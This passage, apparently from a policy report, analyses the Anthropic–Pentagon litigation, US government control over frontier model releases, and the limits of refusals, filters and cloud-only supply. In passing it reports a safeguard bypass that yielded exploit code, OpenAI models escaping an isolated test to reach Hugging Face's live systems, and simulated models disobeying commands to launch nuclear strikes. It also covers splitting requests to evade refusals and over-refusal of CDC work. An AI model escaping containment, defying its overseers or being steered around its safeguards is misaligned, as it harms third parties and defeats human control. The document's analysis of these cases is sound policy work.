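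The courts also disagree about urgency. The Pentagon acted immediately under section 4713, before hearing from Anthropic, yet it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating the day after the determination. It is hard to see why it couldn't have waited a week or two for the company's reply. Even if officials needed to stop Claude from spreading into more systems immediately, while removing it more slowly, they could have paused new installations without designating anyone.

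Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free" to do so. Katsas held that the First Amendment did not oblige the department to continue a relationship it saw as a security risk. A developer that refuses the government's terms therefore has no legal protection against losing the government's business. The litigation is about whether the government may impose further penalties.

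Excluding a developer under Section 4713 punishes it substantially more than letting its agreement lapse. If the Pentagon only let its agreement with Anthropic lapse, Palantir could still put Claude into software it sold to the military, unless the Pentagon objected contract by contract. An exclusion closes this route all at once and comes with an official finding that the company is a security risk. Other customers may take that finding seriously even though it doesn't bind them.

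Employees of two other developers, OpenAI and Google, filed one of 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while the government had one supporting brief, from Thayer. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, but it shows that many people in and around the industry expect the precedent to matter.

### Appeals and current status

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic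 warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly since they leave out the times when the full court let such a ruling stand.

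Appeals in the California case go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. A challenge to the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. The two appeals courts could therefore disagree about why the government acted, and the Supreme Court might have to settle the question.

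Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may for now keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but those contractors may use Claude in work that has nothing to do with the military. Lin's judgment meanwhile protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies from the President's order.

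## How governments gained a say over release and customers

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over Claude, other officials were gaining influence over its newest products. At the start of 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. By July, the federal government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks, and it was reportedly about to begin approving the first customers for the most powerful models.

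### Release as the developer's decision

Developers have long tried to limit misuse by controlling release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study its effects.

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to the public.

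Mythos renewed the White House's interest in Anthropic's products despite the Pentagon's designation. But it also alarmed officials, who began planning to vet new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

The administration went on to take five main steps, only one of which legally obliged a developer to do anything.

| Step | What the law required | What companies did by agreement |
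|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Nothing | Offer officials early access to some models and choose the first customers with them |
| Export-control directive, 12 to 30 June | A licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic made security commitments before the controls ended |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June | Nothing | OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners |
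| Gold Eagle, launched 14 July | Nothing | Share software flaws and, reportedly, submit customer lists for approval |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing | Set up internal monitoring, outside audits and board reviews |

### The June executive order

The federal government began testing unreleased models before the order. Since 2024 a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

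The order also gave the government a say over customers. According to its text in the Federal Register, a developer may give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court if officials treated them unfairly.

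Industry fought for the disclaimer about licensing. An early draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House then cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, including the President's former AI adviser David Sacks. Twelve days later the President signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts this history and argues that federal purchasing can make the scheme compulsory anyway.

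She reasons that few agencies can judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, so they will prefer suppliers that have been through the government's process. Taking part might first earn a bidder a better score and later become a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the certification programme for cloud services, similarly started as guidance, became a practical necessity for selling to the government, and eventually became law. Contractors can also pass such requirements on to a developer that has no federal contract of its own.

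This is a forecast, and FedRAMP took more than a decade to become law. But some of the pressure already exists. Within days of the order, a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with its AI policies. It also covers subcontractors.

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but wouldn't describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only participating companies would know the details. According to Axios' sources in *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release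 of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish the framework. As long as it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to a company they like and one they are fighting in court.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied to a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris. It led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first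 known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials could reasonably have worried that a bypass found so soon after release meant worse ones would follow.

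Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

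Anthropic's published commitments include earlier government access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and significant computing power for government research. Some of this continues work the company was already doing. The commitments are voluntary in form, but Anthropic negotiated them with the government while its best product was offline. None mentions autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the government doesn't appear to have used the directive to win the Pentagon's argument. Lutnick's letter removed the controls on these models, but the government kept the power to impose new ones. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

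### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI said in June that it would restrict new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A request has no legal force, but Anthropic's models went offline the same month, so OpenAI could see what might happen if the government wasn't satisfied.

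On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse of the kind the June order had called for. Its official purpose, as the law firm Steptoe describes it, is to collect reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinate their verification and speed up repairs. That week, however, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

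Officials had already approved customers at least once. Anthropic says it restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after the government's approval on 26 June. The export controls were still in force then, so Anthropic had a legal reason to wait for permission. Gold Eagle is not backed by a comparable legal power. A developer could probably give a customer access over officials' objections, but few companies would want to risk another directive.

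### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page accord of 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, who wanted stricter rules, called the accord "a start".

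The President's AI task force oversees the accord. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord creates no legal penalty for breaking a promise, so the warning presumably refers to the government's other powers over these companies, including procurement, export controls and possible legislation.

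On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

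These promises cover how the companies run themselves, not what governments do with their models. But according to the same report, Emil Michael is one of the task force's vice chairs. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, now helps oversee Anthropic's compliance with the accord.

### The effect on a developer's bargaining position

A developer that refuses to let a government use its model in a particular way has always risked losing the contract. Now it also has to consider whether officials will be less helpful when it wants to release its next model.

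In an example with made-up numbers, a government contract is worth 100 a year to a developer, and each new model earns 10 a day from all customers. An 18-day hold on a release, about as long as the June controls lasted, would cost the developer 180. If refusing the government raises the chance of such a hold by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is 36 per release. A developer that releases four models a year would expect to lose 144, more than the contract is worth. This can put pressure on a company without any official making a threat, as long as the company believes that goodwill affects the chance of a hold.

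RUSI argues that the lack of a common standard makes this worse because each company has to negotiate access alone. A company that the government has just designated a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. It signed the accord in September and two weeks later asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Pentagon. It has not publicly given up its two restrictions. There is also no public evidence that the June directive was retaliation for the earlier dispute. The government made its request about GPT-5.6 to OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

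The effect may be larger on companies that have not refused anything. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access. Tillipman thinks the companies had several motives, including helping to write the terms and avoiding mandatory rules, but that they had also learned from Anthropic's experience. It is hard to know how often companies decide not to ask for a restriction, because those decisions leave no public record.

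### Governments that depend on American models

The June directive showed foreign governments that they could lose a model even when its developer wanted to keep supplying them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A European ministry using a closed American model therefore depends on Washington as well as the developer, and the developer can't promise continuous service if an export-control order can interrupt it.

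This matters most for cyber defence. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government about restoring access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners. American officials therefore had a say in when a foreign bank or power company could use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

European leaders met President Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France, while the models were offline. According to RUSI, they didn't discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but his administration continued to defend the company's designation in court.

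Europe has put more effort into building alternatives. The European Commission had recently announced a "technological sovereignty" package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The shutdown strengthened the case for such projects, but they remain expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Even at the lower rate, a country that matched the leaders today would have to spend 32 times as much in five years to keep up.

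The European Union's AI Act also empowers the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, with outside experts if it wants. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. The EU's powers help it find out whether a model is dangerous, but they don't oblige Washington to let Europeans use it.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, locally controlled computers for running models, shared regional projects, and openly released weights as a fallback. But the best open models are Chinese and may be weaker for cyber defence. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network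 with 32 steps to complete, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

### Whether withholding or staging a release still works

Staged release is still useful for keeping dangerous capabilities from the general public. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer also gives up much less revenue by selling a safeguarded version widely than by keeping the whole model off the market.

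The delay is short, however. Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months after withholding Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities by early May. Just Security also cites reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks, despite its limited release. A few months may be enough to repair the most important software, but a developer can't rely on withholding for much longer.

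It is a weaker way to stop a government from using a model. The June order gives the government access before any other outside user. A developer that wanted to give a model to banks and hospitals but not to the military would have to stay out of the early-access scheme. Staying out is legal but would attract attention.

Developers can partly get round this. Under the order, government access should be subject to appropriate "use" requirements, so a developer could supply a model for testing and forbid operational use. But the National Security Agency, which decides which models the scheme covers, also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. The better a model does in its tests, the more the agency will want to use it. A developer could see whether the agency kept to the agreement if it ran the tests on its own computers, but would have to trust the agency if it handed over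 the weights.

A developer can also refuse to release a model to anyone. This remains legal because none of the five steps requires a release. But the developer would lose all revenue from the model, and the government could still use its older models and its rivals' new ones.

### Security review and leverage over other disputes

Security is a good reason for governments to review models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. If a developer releases such a model too early, many of the victims will be people who never dealt with the developer. The developer also profits from the release, so it isn't a neutral judge of the risk. Intelligence agencies may know which weaknesses hostile states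 are already exploiting, and a central clearinghouse can set a sensible order for getting repairs to hospitals and utilities.

Developers' own precautions have also failed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test it thought was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Just Security argues that regulators should have the legal power to test models and pause dangerous releases, because the public otherwise depends on each company's goodwill.

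The objection is that officials could use the same power to win an unrelated dispute. If a company has angered the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, officials could take longer to review its next model, question its customer list or find its safeguards inadequate. An honest security review might produce the same decisions, so the company would struggle to prove the officials' motive. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder to expose an official who abuses them.

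Tillipman suggests that CAISI publish the standard, accredited outside testers apply it, and the National Security Agency contribute classified information about threats without deciding which models the scheme covers. She accepts that the test questions should stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Under her proposal, a company could compare its treatment with a public standard and with how officials treated its rivals. RUSI similarly thinks a shared standard would make it politically easier for developers to resist pressure.

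Neither proposal would do much about a sudden export-control directive. Anthropic could challenge one in court, but a ruling might come too late to help. Even the fast injunction it won against the Pentagon's measures in March came 17 days after it sued, and the June export controls lasted only 18 days.

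## Building limits into the model and its delivery

Contract terms and control over release give a developer little control over a model that a government already has. The developer can also try to build limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain tasks, putting filters around it, or supplying it only in a form that the company's own staff can supervise. These measures don't depend on anyone reporting a breach, but they can act only on the information that reaches the model, the filter or the staff.

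### What a trained-in refusal can recognise

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some specific tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to refuse others based on the general principles in its constitution. The specific refusals are more predictable, but the principles also cover requests that nobody thought to list.

Both kinds work best when the subject of a request is itself the problem. Instructions for culturing a dangerous germ look alarming no matter who asks for them. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon are much harder to train into a model because they depend on facts outside the conversation. A strike is autonomous if no person reviews the model's recommendation before a weapon fires, and the conversation may not show whether anyone will. Surveillance is "mass" if an agency watches enough people, and a single search doesn't show how many others the agency is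 watching.

An ordinary task can also form one part of a forbidden operation. Suppose an analyst asks for a program that matches two lists by phone number. Shops and hospitals use such programs every day, so the model writes it. The analyst then runs it on purchased location records and a list of protesters. The finished program contains no AI, so model refusals and filters can't stop it at this stage. A model working as an agent might detect more, because it would open the files itself, but it would still have to rely on the purpose stated in its instructions.

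A government can get around a model's refusal in several ways. Its staff can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or send the refused step to another company's model. It can also ask the developer for a more compliant version or, if it has the weights, pay a contractor to retrain the model.

Trained behaviour can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an experiment that put 12 models, including Claude-3.5 and o3-mini, in the role of national decision-makers. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old and the crises were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this. Still, it gives developers a reason not to promise that training alone will keep a model within its limits.

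### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI describes a more elaborate arrangement for its classified work. It supplies its models only through the cloud and runs the safety layer itself, keeping "full discretion" over how that layer works. The layer includes classifiers (programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or suspect), which OpenAI can update. The company says it won't provide models without safety training or install any on "edge" devices, such as computers aboard a drone. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

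The company also said that other developers had weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's findings about Claude Gov largely support this claim, since the model's monitoring tool can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the results. On paper, OpenAI has far more control over a running model than Anthropic ever had.

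However, the evidence for OpenAI's safeguards is OpenAI's own description, while Anthropic's executives described their company's safeguards in court declarations that the government could have challenged. In an internal memo on 27 February, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he wasn't a neutral source either, because he was writing about a rival within hours of the Pentagon cutting off his own company.

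Unlike a trained-in refusal, a safety layer can look at many requests together. A thousand searches for a thousand different Americans may form a pattern even if each looks innocent. But forbidden requests are probably rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a department sends a million requests a day, and 100 of them belong to a forbidden project. A filter that catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 99 forbidden requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. If the filter blocks everything it flags, it stops those 5,000 legitimate requests too. If a person instead spends five minutes checking each flagged request, the developer needs about 53 reviewers with security clearances working eight-hour days. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would probably catch less than 99% of forbidden requests that look like office work.

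Supplying a model only through the cloud keeps its weights off machines that the developer can't reach. OpenAI argues that this also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has lost its data link. But the D.C. Circuit described autonomous warfare as a model identifying a target, deciding that the criteria for an attack are met and launching a strike, and none of those steps has to happen aboard the weapon. A model in a data centre could choose the target and send its location to a drone with much simpler software. Cloud-only supply does even less to prevent surveillance, since analysts can use a model in a data centre for that work. A government can also argue, often correctly, that it needs a local copy because a ship or forward base may lose its connection in wartime.

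Cleared staff can learn what a project is for by talking to the people working on it, which no filter can do. But the government decides which projects they see, and it can withdraw their clearances. An engineer who notices a breach might not be allowed to describe it to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI doesn't say that its staff must approve individual uses.

It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's safety layer blocks a lawful use. The company says it has full discretion over the layer, but the contract extracts it published don't mention that discretion, and they allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes".

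### Google's duty to adjust its settings

Google reportedly gave up this discretion. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the agreement requires Google to help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so the company could hardly use a filter to stop something the Pentagon had decided to do. The reported duty doesn't clearly cover refusals trained into Google's Gemini models, so some of those might remain.

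A filter that the customer controls can still be useful. The Pentagon's leaders might want one that stops a junior officer from looking up a former girlfriend, or that warns an analyst who is about to search for an American by mistake. Such a filter restrains individual users but not the department, which can turn it off.

### The CDC incident and government versions

The commercial version of Claude probably refused some of the CDC's legitimate requests in 2025 because public health research overlaps with biological weapons research. An epidemiologist who wants to know how a virus spreads may type the same words as someone who wants to spread it, and a model that receives only those words has to treat both requests the same way.

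Anthropic helped fix the problem and, in an email during its negotiations with the Pentagon, called the issue "almost resolved". The district court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome.

The refusals delayed some of the CDC's work and later gave the government an argument against Anthropic. According to Parloff's live account of the July hearing before Lin, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said a guardrail had stopped the CDC from doing something permitted, and the Pentagon feared the same would happen when lives were at stake. Lin objected that the agency had been using the commercial model. In September the appeals court took the fear seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models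 shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

Claude declined to answer the CDC's staff but didn't shut down, and they could look for an answer elsewhere. A military unit in the middle of an operation might not have time to do that. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat, but good evidence that refusals designed for the public will obstruct specialists.

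A separate government version is the obvious remedy. Claude Gov, for example, can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to Lin's March ruling, posted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models "don't fully fit" the constitution it wrote for its general models.

Setting a model's limits by customer works well when the customer's identity settles whether a request is legitimate. If the developer knows that the CDC is asking about a virus, it can usually let the model answer. If the Pentagon asks for someone's movements, the developer learns little from knowing who is asking, because the same office might be following a foreign spy or profiling American protesters. A version of the model that helps with the first task will probably help with the second.

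Separate versions also give the customer regular chances to ask for fewer refusals. When a refusal blocks real work, the customer has a good argument for removing it, while the misuse it prevents is hypothetical and hard to count. The essay *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* expects many militaries to go further and insist on auditing and influencing post-training, the later stage of training when a developer shapes how a model behaves. The Pentagon apparently hadn't gone that far with Anthropic. Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon had never asked for a special model, only to use the existing product without outside restrictions.

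### Who controls the limit

The government's lawyers explained why a customer distrusts limits that a supplier controls. Harlow argued that an army can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but can't inspect a model that way, and that each new version gives the developer another chance to slip in a guardrail. Sharon Swingle, who argued for the government in the D.C. Circuit, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Thayer adds that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

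Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a saboteur would be the least likely person to take a principled stand over usage restrictions, because he would promise anything and then do his damage. This is a strong answer to the charge that Anthropic was a secret enemy, but it doesn't answer Thayer, because an honest supplier's limit can still get in a commander's way.

Giving the customer control over the limits, as in Google's agreement, removes this worry but also most of the restraint. To stop a department from doing something, a developer needs a limit that the department can't switch off, which is the kind of limit a military has most reason to reject.

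OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon will sometimes accept a supplier's controls. By OpenAI's account, it can update classifiers while its models are in use, which is much closer to control during an operation than anything Anthropic had. Yet the Pentagon reached that agreement only three days before Emil Michael completed a memorandum warning that Anthropic might alter Claude during a battle. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon expected its classifiers to block only uses both sides had already ruled out. Swingle suggested in court that the main issue with Anthropic was trust. If so, the Pentagon can accept a supplier's controls when the two agree on their purpose.

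### Disclosed and jointly tested limits

A developer could try to earn that trust by letting the department inspect every limit. The two would write down a set of requests that the model must refuse and a larger set that it must answer, including awkward but legitimate ones like the CDC's. Both would test each new version on these requests before the department installed it, and neither would change the model or its filters afterwards without telling the other. The department could keep an emergency override, as long as each use left a record that both could read.

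The Pentagon already tests each new model and could add the agreed refusals to those tests. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. That group could write common tests. Help Net Security suggests that countries trying to verify each other's military AI begin by agreeing which weights, code, training data and logs to open for inspection, with protections for secrets. A supplier and its customer could do the same, and they have more reason to cooperate than those countries do.

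Testing can make unexpected behavior rare but can't rule it out. If 3,000 realistic prompts produce no unexpected refusals, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A command that sends 100,000 similar requests might still get nearly 100 refusals. The rule also holds only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Help Net Security compares the danger to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment.

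Joint limits work well for problems like the CDC's, where the agency and the developer want the same thing but the model obstructs it. They are much weaker against a department that wants the forbidden use, since it can refuse to agree, drop the limit at the next renewal or switch to another model. But officials who had accepted a limit and later changed their minds would have to tell the developer, and Anthropic could not count on being told with Claude Gov.

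Disclosing a limit currently gives a developer little legal protection. The D.C. Circuit's majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. On that reading, even a fully disclosed limit can count as manipulating the product. The majority also let Pete Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of examining each possible use of Claude, which joint limits require. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have protected a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

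### Evidence that a model is unfit for a task

A developer's simplest option is to publish tests showing that its model does a job badly. The developer can do this without access to the customer's network, and the customer can't undo it. The results also give officials a reason to hold back from using the model for that job, even if they don't share the company's values.

When Anthropic put this argument to the Pentagon, Hegseth replied that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Their silence doesn't show that their models are more reliable, but it was enough for the Pentagon, which wanted to go ahead. Lin's ruling summarises Anthropic's conclusions but gives no failure rates, so it isn't clear how much test data the Pentagon had.

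Failure rates would have made the argument harder to dismiss. If a model had chosen all 13,000 of the targets that the military struck with Maven's help in Iran, and was wrong 2% of the time, it would have picked 260 wrong targets. To decide whether that rules out using the model, an official would also need to know how often the present combination of people and software is wrong. If that rate is 4%, the test result favors using the model. A developer that wants to show its model is unfit therefore has to test the current method too, and would need the military's help to do so.

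Such evidence matters more when a rule requires officials to consider it. Because Directive 3000.09 calls for rigorous testing, an officer who fielded an autonomous weapon after a published failure would have to justify that decision if the weapon killed the wrong people. But Hegseth could loosen that requirement.

Outside testing would help with the problem of silent rivals because it can cover every supplier at once. In a study described by Help Net Security, researchers ran five models, including GPT-4 and Claude-2, through simulated cyberattacks and invasions, and all five tended to escalate. A buyer could fairly object that these were old, off-the-shelf models in a war game. Tests of the government versions on actual military tasks would be much harder to dismiss. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is pressing for better testing before the Pentagon deploys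 such systems, according to Axios.

Publishing bad results can also hurt the developer. Two appeals judges have counted Claude's unpredictability against Anthropic. A developer that documents its model's failures in detail may lose a sale to one that kept quiet about the same failures.

The argument that a model is too unreliable also weakens as models improve. Anthropic can say that Claude isn't yet good enough to choose targets, but a later version might be, and the company would then need a different reason to refuse. It already has one for domestic surveillance, which it opposes as a violation of fundamental rights. That objection doesn't depend on reliability, since a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective.

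## Refusing or withdrawing when other suppliers are willing

A developer that can't write its limits into the contract or build them into the model can still refuse the work or withdraw from it. This keeps the developer out of a use it objects to, but it rarely stops the government, which needs only one adequate supplier.

### The chance that every supplier refuses

Suppose that several suppliers could do a job the government wants done, and that each independently refuses with probability 0.8, which would make the industry unusually scrupulous. With five suppliers, all of them refuse only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and with eight, only 17% of the time. A single company's refusal prevents the work only if all its rivals also refuse, which happens 41% of the time with four rivals and 21% with seven.

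Real refusals aren't independent, which can make unanimous refusal more or less likely. Suppliers may share a norm. If each refuses with probability 0.99 in the half of cases where the norm is strong, and 0.61 in the other half, the average is still 0.8, but unanimous refusal becomes much more likely. But a refusal also leaves business for rivals to pick up. If the first company's refusal lowers each rival's probability of refusing to 0.6, unanimous refusal becomes very unlikely.

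| Illustrative assumption | All five refuse | All eight refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals | 33% | 17% |
| A norm that is strong half the time | 52% | 47% |
| One refusal tempts the rest | 10% | 2% |

On 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman may have meant what he said, since OpenAI did negotiate some limits. But the deal gave the Pentagon a supplier when a second refusal would have hurt the Pentagon most.

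Smaller companies benefited too. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that defence start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. Even a large financial stake in the company that refused doesn't seem to stop a rival from making a deal with the Pentagon. Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic when it signed a classified agreement in April, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

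The government's treatment of Anthropic probably also discouraged other developers from refusing, because it showed them how the government might respond. A norm against a particular use is hard to maintain when the government punishes the first company to act on it and pays another company instead.

### Who replaced Claude

In mid-February the Pentagon had no substitute ready for Claude. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified ones. The developers of those three models had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified work, so they had less left to refuse. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an administration official conceded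 there would have to be "an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic.

OpenAI and xAI signed classified agreements first, and Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret and top secret work, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised to operate on them (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

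The eight agreements provide fewer than eight substitutes for Claude. Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had closed frontier models that the Pentagon was already using. With three suppliers and the same made-up refusal rate of 0.8, all three would refuse 51% of the time. A developer's refusal is therefore most likely to matter when there are few adequate suppliers, and the Pentagon has been trying to increase their number. Writing about the May agreements, Fudan University argues that using several suppliers at once dilutes each company's ability to enforce its own usage policy.

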